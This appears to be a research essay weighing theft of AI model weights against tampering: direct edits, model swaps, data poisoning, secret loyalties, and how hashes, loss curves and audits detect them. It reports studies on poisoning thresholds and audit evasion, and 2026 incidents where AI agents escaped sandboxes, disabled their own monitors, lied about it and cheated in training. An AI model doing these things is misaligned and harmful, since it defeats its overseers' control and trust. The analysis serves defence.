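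An edit can still fail after the attacker has made it, because the developer may restore an earlier copy of the file or release a new version trained from an unedited checkpoint. Further training of the edited copy is less certain to remove the edit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors in pre-trained language models persisted through fine-tuning.

A model swap gives the attacker more control than any other route, because the attacker can train the poisoned version separately and test it thoroughly before installing it. It also requires the most access. The substitute has to behave like the original almost all of the time, and the most practical way to build one is to start from the original's weights. An outsider would therefore have to either steal the model or make the poisoned version unnoticed on the developer's own machines, and then break into the systems that serve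 users. Stronger protection against theft would make a swap harder for outsiders, but it would do less to stop an insider who already has access to both the weights and the serving systems.

The SolarWinds intruders did something like a swap with ordinary software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the intruders corrupted the system that assembles SolarWinds' programs, so that developers saw their own code while the finished product contained the intruders' files. The intruders tested their software on SolarWinds' servers for months before they attacked any customer. An attacker who swapped an AI model and evaded a fingerprint check would still have to repeat the swap for each new version the developer released.

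### Poisoning public data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of a model's training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker who planted text on the public web had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That made the attack look impractical against large models, because even 0.1% of a 100-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens.

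They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained three models for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

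One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. This held although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German on a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed for this second attack changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Larger models may even be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion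 parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or about 1.7 megabytes at four characters a token. Banerjee and Aarne's lower total of about a megabyte implies documents of about 1,150 tokens. At the speed at which stealing the weights would take 23 days, sending either amount would take a second or two. This comparison understates the difficulty of poisoning, however, because other steps are harder than sending the text.

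Developers filter their data, so most poisoned documents may never reach the model. If a filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. Those 250,000 documents contain about 420 million tokens, or 287 million if the documents are shorter, which is only 0.00042% or 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. For comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, and so poison about 0.27% of DOLMA, a common training dataset.

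This calculation extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested in the experiment. The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, so 100 trillion is nearly 400 times as many, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne take the experiment to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size, and they may be right, but this is a guess about frontier models.

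The calculation also assumes that each document has the same independent chance of getting past the filter. Real filters detect patterns, so if the documents resemble one another, a filter may catch nearly all of them or let nearly all of them through, depending on whether it detects the pattern they share. If it does, planting a thousand times as many would not help.

A backdoor planted through poisoned data may not survive further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Their backdoors were also simple, and training a coding agent to insert flaws only in certain circumstances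 might require many more poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne doubt whether poisoned web data could instil a sophisticated secret loyalty at all, because it gives the attacker too little precision.

There is also little evidence of harm from public poisoning outside the laboratory. Banerjee examined Russia's Pravda network, around 150 websites that have published millions of articles optimised for AI crawlers, and found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and affected a model's behaviour. Chatbots sometimes cite the sites, but mostly when they search the web for topics on which reliable information is scarce.

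The Pliny the Liberator cases are stronger evidence that public text can create a working backdoor than that an attacker can create one on purpose. The Grok 4 backdoor was apparently an accident. Banerjee and Aarne say the DeepSeek R1 backdoor was deliberate, citing an account that Pliny co-wrote. In the earlier essay, Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories.

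### Poisoning private data

Post-training offers a poisoner much more control. Most of the data comes from private sources, so the attacker generally has to be an insider, steal an insider's credentials or infiltrate a contractor that supplies the data. With access to the company's systems, the attacker can study how the developer filters its data and write examples that will pass. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers check this data less carefully, because they expect outsiders to poison the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. Outsiders can still tamper with post-training through user feedback, which companies train on. A group of users could coax a model into giving biased answers and then rate those answers "thumbs up".

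In Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and the backdoor survived standard safety training. A filter might catch this attack because the trigger appears in plain text in the training data. More recent methods are better hidden. In one, called Phantom Transfer, a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack.

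Two other methods use data that looks harmless. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from output unrelated to that trait. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. In an inductive backdoor, a model learns both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from innocuous examples, so neither has to appear in the training data.

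Both methods have limitations for an attacker. Subliminal learning works only if the teacher and student share the same base model, so the attacker would need a compromised version of the developer's model and a way to get its output into the training set. Generalisation can be hard to predict. Banerjee describes a model that researchers trained to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals. An attacker who wanted one behaviour might likewise get a different one, or several, and every unwanted behaviour gives testers something else to notice.

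### How many people a developer has to trust

An insider could make all of these attacks easier except poisoning public data, which needs no inside help. Nevo offered Rodriguez and Harris a simple calculation for theft. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98% confident that any given one of them won't steal them. If each person's conduct is independent of the others', the chance that nobody steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance that at least one person does.

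The 98% is an illustration, and Nevo's account suggests it may be too pessimistic. If the "hundreds" of people with access in 2024 meant 300, the same calculation would give only a 0.2% chance that none of them would steal the weights. Nobody has confirmed such a theft, so either some thefts have gone unnoticed or employees are more trustworthy than the calculation assumes. The result is very sensitive to the assumed trustworthiness. If each of the 50 people were 99.9% trustworthy, the chance that none would betray the company would rise to 95%.

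The assumption that employees act independently is doubtful too. A spy agency that recruits one employee may recruit several, and a company in turmoil may have many disgruntled staff at once. If betrayals cluster, the chance of having no traitors is higher than 36%, but a company that has one is more likely to have a second. This matters for a rule that requires two people to approve each change, because the rule fails if they conspire.

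The arithmetic is the same for write access. If 50 people can change the weights and each is 98% trustworthy, there is again about a 36% chance that none will abuse the permission. If different people have read and write access, the company has to trust 100 employees, and the chance that all of them are loyal falls to about 13%. If the same 50 people have both, the chance stays at 36%, but a disloyal employee could either steal the weights or tamper with them.

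An insider who uses read access to steal the weights is closer to completing an attack than one who uses write access to tamper with them, because a change still has to survive testing and later training. So if there is a 64% chance that somebody tries to tamper with the weights, the chance that users end up with a model compromised this way is lower.

The people who could tamper with a model's weights are harder to count than those who could steal them. A developer can list everyone with permission to read or write the weights file, but the people who could influence its contents also include the staff who select training data, maintain the filters and write the training software, and the contractors who supply worked examples. Some of them may never have had access to the weights, so a company could cut its list of authorised readers from several hundred to 20 without shrinking this larger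 group.

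## What attackers stand to gain

Someone who steals a model can use it, while tampering gives an attacker influence over other people's use of it. Theft therefore tends to suit groups that have no frontier model of their own. The head of an AI company already has one, so they have little reason to steal it, but they may have reasons to alter it.

Banerjee and Aarne rate how likely different actors are to attempt tampering, and put states first.

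| Actor | Likelihood of tampering | What the actor risks if caught |
|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation |
| Employees, including executives | Moderately likely | Criminal prosecution, civil liability |
| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed | Military retaliation, prosecution |
| AI agents with goals of their own | No rating, but possible in the near future | Retraining, modification or shutdown |
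| Criminals | Not a leading concern | Not listed |

These ratings are judgements because too few attacks are known to base them on counts. They leave out rival companies and don't cover theft, so tampering and theft have to be compared actor by actor.

### What a stolen copy is worth

RAND says that stealing the weights would give a thief access to an AI company's "crown jewels". Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make much money from the weights. Anyone who sold public access to a stolen model would have to compete with the developer, which has more chips and lower costs per user. If the stolen model were better than anything on the market, the developer could release it too and charge less.

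A thief could instead sell the weights to a government. Banerjee thinks some might pay $100 million or more, but only governments competing to build the most advanced AI would be interested. A buyer would also learn little from the weights about building the next model. They reveal the architecture but generally not the training methods, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents that the thief can get it to repeat.

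Stolen weights also age quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol was a recent release in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*. By early October, OpenAI's internal agents were running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A thief who stole GPT-5.6 Sol in July would have had an outdated model within three months. That matters a great deal to a competitor but much less to a terrorist, because a model that can help with a weapon in July can still do so in October.

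Open-weight models further reduce the value of stolen ones. If a free model is only a few months behind the stolen one, the thief gains only those few months. In August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would "soon" match the hacking abilities that OpenAI's agents had just shown. Terrorists and criminals also have less to gain from theft, because once an open-weight model is good enough for a particular crime, they can remove its safeguards and don't need to steal a better one.

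A company can also copy many of a model's abilities by querying it through an ordinary account, a practice called distillation. This gives it less reason to risk stealing the weights. MeriTalk reported that the six Chinese firms US agencies accused of distillation in September 2026 had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' approach to model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

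Distillation may become harder. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argues that distilled models' abilities may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation. If so, better defences would make stolen weights more valuable again.

None of these substitutes works well for a model that the developer has not released. Outsiders cannot query it, and open-weight models may be further behind it than they are behind released models. Banerjee considers such a model well worth stealing if it speeds up AI research, and imagines one that makes research five times faster. In six months, a country using it would do work that would otherwise have taken 30 months, a gain of two years, assuming that it had enough chips and that nothing else slowed it down. Developers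 do have unreleased models, though perhaps none that speeds up research that much. For example, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Criminals and terrorists

Banerjee and Aarne argue that criminals would rather steal weights than tamper with them, because tampering takes a lot of skill and earns little compared with theft or ordinary crimes such as ransomware.

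Banerjee and Aarne consider one way that tampering might be profitable. If hedge funds relied on a model for economic analysis, an attacker could poison it to be too optimistic about certain shares, buy those shares early and sell them once the funds had pushed up the price. They doubt that this would be worth the trouble, because the attacker could not predict how much the model would affect real trades, would have to time the purchases correctly, and might attract regulators' attention.

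If a biased model raised a company's share price by 2%, an attacker would need to hold about $5 billion of the shares to make $100 million, the price that Banerjee suggests a government might pay for stolen weights. Borrowing would reduce the cash required, but a position of that size would still be hard to hide.

The comparison favours theft less than it seems to, though, because Banerjee's own essay implies that a criminal would struggle to find a buyer for stolen weights. The market-manipulation example may also be the wrong test, because a tampered coding model that left the same hidden flaw in thousands of companies' software would give a ransomware gang thousands of potential victims. Tampering could therefore be a way to carry out ransomware attacks, which Banerjee and Aarne treat as an alternative to it. Most criminals will probably keep to crimes simpler than theft or tampering,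 at least until they can buy a working backdoor.

A backdoor could also give an attacker much of what stealing the weights would. Banerjee describes one that switches off a model's safeguards for anyone who knows a password. The attacker could then misuse the model through an ordinary account, without moving terabytes of weights or finding servers to run them on. But the developer could still see the attacker's requests.

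Tampering would suit terrorists, who generally lack the money and skill to steal a frontier model. They might aim to bias a popular model towards their cause or to make American military drones fail. But Banerjee and Aarne expect them to manage only crude poisoning of public data, which developers can detect more easily.

### Rival companies

A company that wants to catch up needs to know how to build good models, so it may value a competitor's methods more than the weights themselves. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Stolen weights would still save a company the cost of training, but it would have trouble using them openly. Banerjee points out that a developer could plant a harmless backdoor in its own model and later type the passphrase into a suspicious competitor's product to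 see whether it responds.

A rival can profit from tampering when the public finds out, provided that nobody traces the attack. In a scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese operatives poison an American coding model. The developer discovers the damage nine months later, customers lose confidence, and Chinese companies gain market share. A spy, by contrast, loses a source of information when somebody finds a backdoor.

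There seems to be no public case of an AI company tampering with another's model. Likely reasons are the legal risk and the possibility that a scandal about one company's model could make customers distrust everyone's. Distillation is safer and more directly useful. The Chinese government may also tolerate it, since Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the government was probably aware of the six firms' distillation campaigns.

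### States and the record of sabotage

States have the resources for either attack. A state that is behind in AI has more to gain from theft, while one that has caught up has more to gain from weakening or subverting its rival's models. Even a powerful state has to choose its targets, because it has a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws to exploit and may not want to use them on a minor operation.

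One possible gain from subversion is intelligence. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme on hidden backdoors in AI in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), gives the example of a poisoned AI system meant to detect network intruders. An attacker who includes the backdoor's trigger in their traffic could get past the system every time.

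Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models now, because the US and China are not in an urgent race and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. But they find it plausible that AI will soon become central to weapons and their development. If it does, they expect sabotage attempts, because state sabotage has usually targeted military technology or critical infrastructure.

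Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known precedent for covert tampering. It altered the speed of Iranian uranium centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Slowing a rival's training run while its monitoring looked normal would be similar. But Stuxnet's creators had to make machines fail in a known way, which is simpler than giving a model a complicated hidden behaviour. Iran also found the problem and replaced the machines.

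In Operation Merlin, the CIA gave Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon component. This resembles data poisoning because the CIA intended Iran to build the flaws into its own work. The operation may have backfired. The journalist James Risen reported that the Russian scientist who delivered the designs noticed a flaw and hinted at it to the Iranians, who could then have learned from the correct parts.

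Crypto AG is a closer match for subversion. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought this Swiss maker of encryption machines in 1970 and rigged its products so that they could read customers' messages. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. Journalists published the full story in 2020, though suspicions had reached the press decades earlier. Customers relied on machines that worked well for them while also serving the secret owners. But the agencies owned the company and did not have to break into it, so the case is better evidence of what a state could do with a developer it controlled than of how easily it could tamper with a foreign one.

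*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that sabotage could become a normal part of competition over AI. The paper expects that if one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and presents it as a threat that the authors hope would discourage states from racing. This is both a prediction and a proposal, and no state has publicly adopted it. It is also more about delaying a project than controlling the resulting model. A backdoor would make a poor deterrent because it is useful only while the other side doesn't know about it, and deterrence requires the other side to know about the threat.

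Banerjee suggests that survivorship bias may explain why so few precedents for sabotage are known: the public never hears about the most successful operations, because victims are embarrassed and attackers have no reason to advertise. This is plausible, and the Crypto AG operation lasted for decades. But nobody has a good estimate of what fraction of operations eventually become public, so the number of hidden ones is unknown. If the fraction is half, the three known cases imply about six in total, while one in 20 would imply about 60. The same reasoning applies to undiscovered thefts, so it gives no particular reason to worry more about tampering.

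### Employees and company leaders

An employee with a grievance may care more about hurting the company than about making money. Sabotage suits this motive because, unlike theft, it doesn't require a buyer for the weights or servers to run them on. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern it accused of maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial models and called rumours of much larger losses exaggerated.

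The ByteDance case is evidence that an AI company has worried about sabotage by its own staff, but the sabotage is still only alleged. ByteDance accused the intern of disrupting training, not of planting a backdoor. The alleged attack is closer to the attacks on training infrastructure that Banerjee and Aarne exclude from their study than to those they rank highest.

A disgruntled employee could also publish the weights. Banerjee suggests that someone might do this because they believe powerful models should be open to everybody. The leak would do immediate and lasting damage to the developer, but the company might be able to identify the culprit from its access records.

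Employees may also have foreign sponsors, whose interests then matter more than the employees' own. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a listening device in a conference room that executives used. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit the engineer for an AI initiative. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights. If the allegations are true, the immediate target was executives' conversations, which makes this a breach of confidentiality but not a theft of weights.

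Company leaders have the clearest reason to prefer tampering to theft, because they can already use the weights. A model secretly loyal to them could influence customers, regulators or the public on their behalf, or even help them take power. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be greatest when a company suddenly pulls far ahead of its competitors.

They mention Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of what can happen when powerful people are not accountable, but it is also a precedent for a backdoor. Volkswagen equipped millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, about six years after the company began selling such cars. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims in the United States. The potential penalty did not deter the people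 responsible, perhaps because they did not expect to be caught.

### AI agents

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, could in principle benefit from either attack. It could escape its developer's control by copying its own weights to computers that nobody monitors. It could also tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals, so that they would persist even if the developer shut the agent down. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were probably not yet capable of such tampering.

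Events later in 2026 make the lack of ability less reassuring. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR also found that the agents researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their work because they wrongly believed that the test would check how they had reached their answers.

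Two more cases followed in October. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team, and three days later OpenAI found that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed its own monitor and then told a programmer that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

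The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety reports that Claude models broke into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, and that one model uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Developers train models on public code, so an agent that uploads malicious code could unintentionally contaminate later training data.

These incidents show that agents can reach systems a tamperer would need and sometimes interfere with the checks on their own behaviour. The incidents are much weaker evidence that agents want to change a model's goals. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their answers. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes other OpenAI models that overstepped their limits to complete assignments. In October OpenAI said the agents might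 have been over-persistent in a "benign" way, but that it had no "satisfying explanation".

None of these reports describes an agent deliberately altering a model's weights. But an agent can affect its own weights indirectly by cheating during training, because when cheating earns rewards, training adjusts the weights to make cheating more likely. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that training then reinforced them. This produces a model its developer did not want, even though nobody, including the agent, planned to subvert it.

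### How long each attack pays

Stolen weights lose value as they age, while a tampered model stays useful to the attacker until somebody discovers the change or replaces the model. A simple calculation, using only illustrative numbers, helps to compare the two.

Suppose a tampered model is worth *v* a month to the attacker. The attack ends when the developer either discovers the change, at a rate of *h* a month, or replaces the model with a clean one, at a rate of *r* a month. On average the attack lasts 1/(*h* + *r*) months, so its expected worth is *v*/(*h* + *r*). For comparison, suppose a stolen copy starts out equally valuable and loses 15% of its remaining value each month.

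| Attack | Calculation | Expected worth, in months of initial value |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, with clean successors | 1 / (0.10 + 0.15) | 4 |
| Tampering that successors inherit | 1 / 0.10 | 10 |
| Theft | 1 / 0.15 | 6.7 |

On these assumptions, theft is worth more than tampering that disappears with the next release but less than tampering that passes from one model to the next. Banerjee suggests that tampering might pass on if a secretly loyal model deliberately gave its successors the same loyalty, or if a poisoned model produced synthetic data on which the developer trained later models. Nobody has shown either happening in a frontier company's real training runs, so setting *r* to zero is the most favourable assumption for the attacker.

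The attacker also stands to lose *C* if identified. Let *q* be the chance that discovery leads investigators to the attacker. Discovery comes before replacement with probability *h*/(*h* + *r*), which is 40% in the first case and 100% in the second. Subtracting the expected loss gives a net gain of (*v* − *qhC*)/(*h* + *r*).

If *q* is 50% and *h* is 0.10, tampering is worthwhile only when a month's benefit exceeds 5% of the penalty for being identified. A state that fears sanctions might therefore decline an attack that would appeal to someone anonymously poisoning public websites, for whom *q* is close to zero. The threshold is the same whether or not successor models inherit the change, because inheritance increases the expected gain and the expected penalty in the same proportion.

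Some attackers benefit only once rather than every month. A state that plants a backdoor to make enemy drones fail on the first day of a war gains nothing until that day. If the war starts in 12 months, the chance that the backdoor is still in place is about 5% if successor models are clean and 30% if they inherit it. A terrorist may likewise need a stolen model only once, in which case its loss of value over time hardly matters.

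### Stealing a model in order to tamper with it

Theft can be a step toward tampering rather than an alternative to it, because an outsider who plans a model swap may have to steal the model first. With a stolen copy, the attacker can also revise a backdoor until it passes the tests the developer is likely to run, without the developer seeing the failed attempts.

This preparation could make tampering considerably more valuable. If private testing halves the discovery rate in the illustrative model from 0.10 to 0.05, the expected worth of tampering rises from four months to five when successors are clean, and from 10 months to 20 when they inherit the change. But the attacker has to work quickly, because an altered copy is useless for a swap once the developer has moved to a new model, though it may still help the attacker work out how to poison the next one.

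An attacker who steals a model's weights may not need to plant a backdoor in the developer's copy. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers can sometimes exploit these weaknesses as they would a deliberate backdoor. Someone with the weights could search for them in private and then use them against the developer's version.

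A state with an equally capable model of its own may still want to steal a rival's weights. The stolen model would add little to what the state's own AI could do, but it would be an exact copy of a system that the rival's companies, government and armed forces might be using.

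## How each attack is discovered

Stealing a model leaves the original unchanged, so examining it cannot reveal the theft. Any evidence would be in the records of who opened the file and what left the network.

Those records can be hard to interpret. A developer regularly sends two terabytes of data to its own servers, so only the destination or timing of a transfer may look odd. An insider who reads the weights may be doing their job. An intruder who controls a server may be able to delete its logs, though the tamper-proof logging that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would make this harder.

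Tampering with the finished file leaves similar records and also changes the weights. Poisoning changes the weights too, but it does so through the developer's own training run, so the logs may look normal.

| Attack | Trace in the developer's records | Trace in the weights | Does comparing the weights with the approved file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone read the file and moved a lot of data | None | No |
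| Edit or swap after approval | Someone wrote to the file | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned private data | Someone added or changed training examples | Yes, mixed with everything else the model learned | No |
| Poisoned public data | Ordinary collection of web pages | Yes, mixed with everything else the model learned | No |

### What a hash comparison can catch

A cryptographic hash lets a developer catch a model swap. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build another file that matches a given hash.

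A developer could use hashes in four steps:

1. When testing ends, compute the hash of the approved weights.
2. Sign the hash and store it where people who can change the weights cannot change it.
3. Have each server compute the hash of its own copy before running it.
4. Refuse any copy whose hash differs from the signed one.

The signature check on arrival detects edits of any size, whether an attacker alters six weights or replaces the whole model. To get past it, the attacker would have to obtain the signing key, disable the check, or change the weights in a server's memory afterward. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends further checks after arrival.

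If the tampering happens during training, the method fails at step 1, because the approved file is already compromised. The developer cannot compute the correct hash in advance, because the final weights are unknown until training ends. It could train the model twice and compare the results, but even without tampering, two runs normally start from different random weights and end with different files. If the developer fixed every random choice so that the runs matched, both would include the poisoned documents and produce the backdoor. The developer would need a run on clean data to get the right reference, but if it could tell which data was clean, it would train the model on that data in the first place.

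Hashes can still narrow down when tampering took place. If a developer hashes its datasets and checkpoints, any change between one stage and the next will cause a mismatch. A matching hash shows that the data hasn't changed since someone approved it, but the data may already have contained poison at that point.

### Whether direct edits are easy to notice

Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct edits are easy to spot is based on two crude kinds of edit, zeroed weights and random noise. Anyone with the weights can detect zeroing by counting the zeros. Noise sharply raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and developers would see the jump because they record the loss at every checkpoint.

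A targeted edit can leave a model's loss and test accuracy almost unchanged. In experiments described in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a language model edited the weights of three small models to plant backdoors that worked up to 99.2% of the time. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by only 0.43%, so the loss rose by about 0.004. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely changed, partly because new errors on one type of answer offset improvements on another.

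Zeng and colleagues obtained similar results on larger models by rewriting fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. In a test of computer skills, the unedited Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, solved 41 of 88 tasks, while the edited versions each solved 37. The models attempted each task once, so the difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

Loss curves are therefore weak protection against a skilled editor. Banerjee and Aarne's conclusion still holds for a developer with an untouched copy, who can compare hashes or subtract one file from the other to see exactly which weights changed. That conclusion is less reliable for a company that downloads a modified model from a public website, or for a developer if an insider edits the weights before anyone records a hash.

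Zeng and colleagues also tested whether AI auditors could find their edits without a clean copy. Each auditor had up to two hours with each model and could inspect its weights and run it.

| Auditor | 114 edited models | 103 unedited models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Flagged 73%, no verdict on 27% | Flagged 1, no verdict on 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Flagged 56%, called 41% clean | Flagged 2, called 96 clean |

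Astra almost never classified a model as clean, so it was more useful for raising suspicions than for resolving them. A separate statistical detector, which looked for neurons with unusual weights, flagged 32 of 35 edited models but also 3 of 31 unedited ones. All the edited models were made from three originals using one family of techniques, and the experiment did not test the detector on other kinds of edits.

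### Questioning a secretly loyal model

An auditor who suspects poisoning may have only the model itself to examine. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much an auditor can learn by questioning it. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models were meant to encourage users who expressed extreme views to act on them when this would help the politician, even through violence or sabotage, and to behave normally otherwise.

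The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour, while others showed the model refusing because the circumstances were wrong or the user favoured a different politician. In new conversations that met the conditions, the loyalty activated about 70% of the time at all three model sizes. It activated in at most 2.5% of conversations with the wrong circumstances and 1% of those with the wrong politician. When trained without the examples of refusal, the 7-billion-parameter model misfired in about a fifth of both kinds of conversation.

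Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box techniques. They asked about the loyalty directly, wrote the opening of the model's answer for it to continue, did the same with its private notes, had it continue raw text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. For each technique, they ran ten fixed prompts three times each. They repeated the audit with five levels of knowledge.

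| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |
| 5 | Both the circumstances and the principal | Not comparable, since the auditor is only confirming a known loyalty |

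The most surprising result is at level 3, where auditors who knew when the loyalty activated, but not whom it served, still found nothing. Zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but every technique scored zero on every model size at the first three levels.

Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did little better. At the first three levels, it could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, human reviewers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations. But the smallest original model, with no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so an auditor also needs to know how an unmodified model responds to such extreme prompts.

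Changing the politician is a useful control. When Lamerton and Roger used the fixed prompts at level 5 on the 7-billion-parameter model, the detection rate was 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

### Searching the training data instead

Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary ones, then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were.

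| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

In models trained on these mixtures, the loyalty still activated in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations, but the fixed prompts almost never exposed it. So a developer who checked only the finished model would probably miss a loyalty that a quick scan of the data could have revealed.

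The scan would be much less useful at the low concentrations of poison that matter in pre-training. In each sample, two innocent conversations received the top rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In Souly and colleagues' largest experiment, poison made up only 0.00016% of the training data. If the same share of documents were poisoned, a million documents would contain one or two poisoned ones, and the scan would raise about 20,000 false alarms.

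However, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyalty should require more poison than a simple backdoor, because the model has to learn whom to serve and apply this in new situations, and that filtering is therefore more promising against loyalties. Consistent with this, Lamerton and Roger found that a backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after 896 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. But attackers can also hide a preference in harmless-looking data, as in Phantom Transfer, and Lamerton and Roger did not test their scan against such data.

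These models were small, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. An attacker with better training data could produce a loyalty that activates more reliably, and a frontier model might be better at concealing it. But the detection rate was low partly because the loyalty often failed to activate in Petri's conversations, even when the auditor set up the right conditions. A loyalty that activated in more situations would be more useful to the attacker but would also give auditors more chances to see it.

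### Looking inside the model

White-box methods might do better. Lamerton and Roger point out that simple measurements of a network's internal activity detected earlier "sleeper agents".

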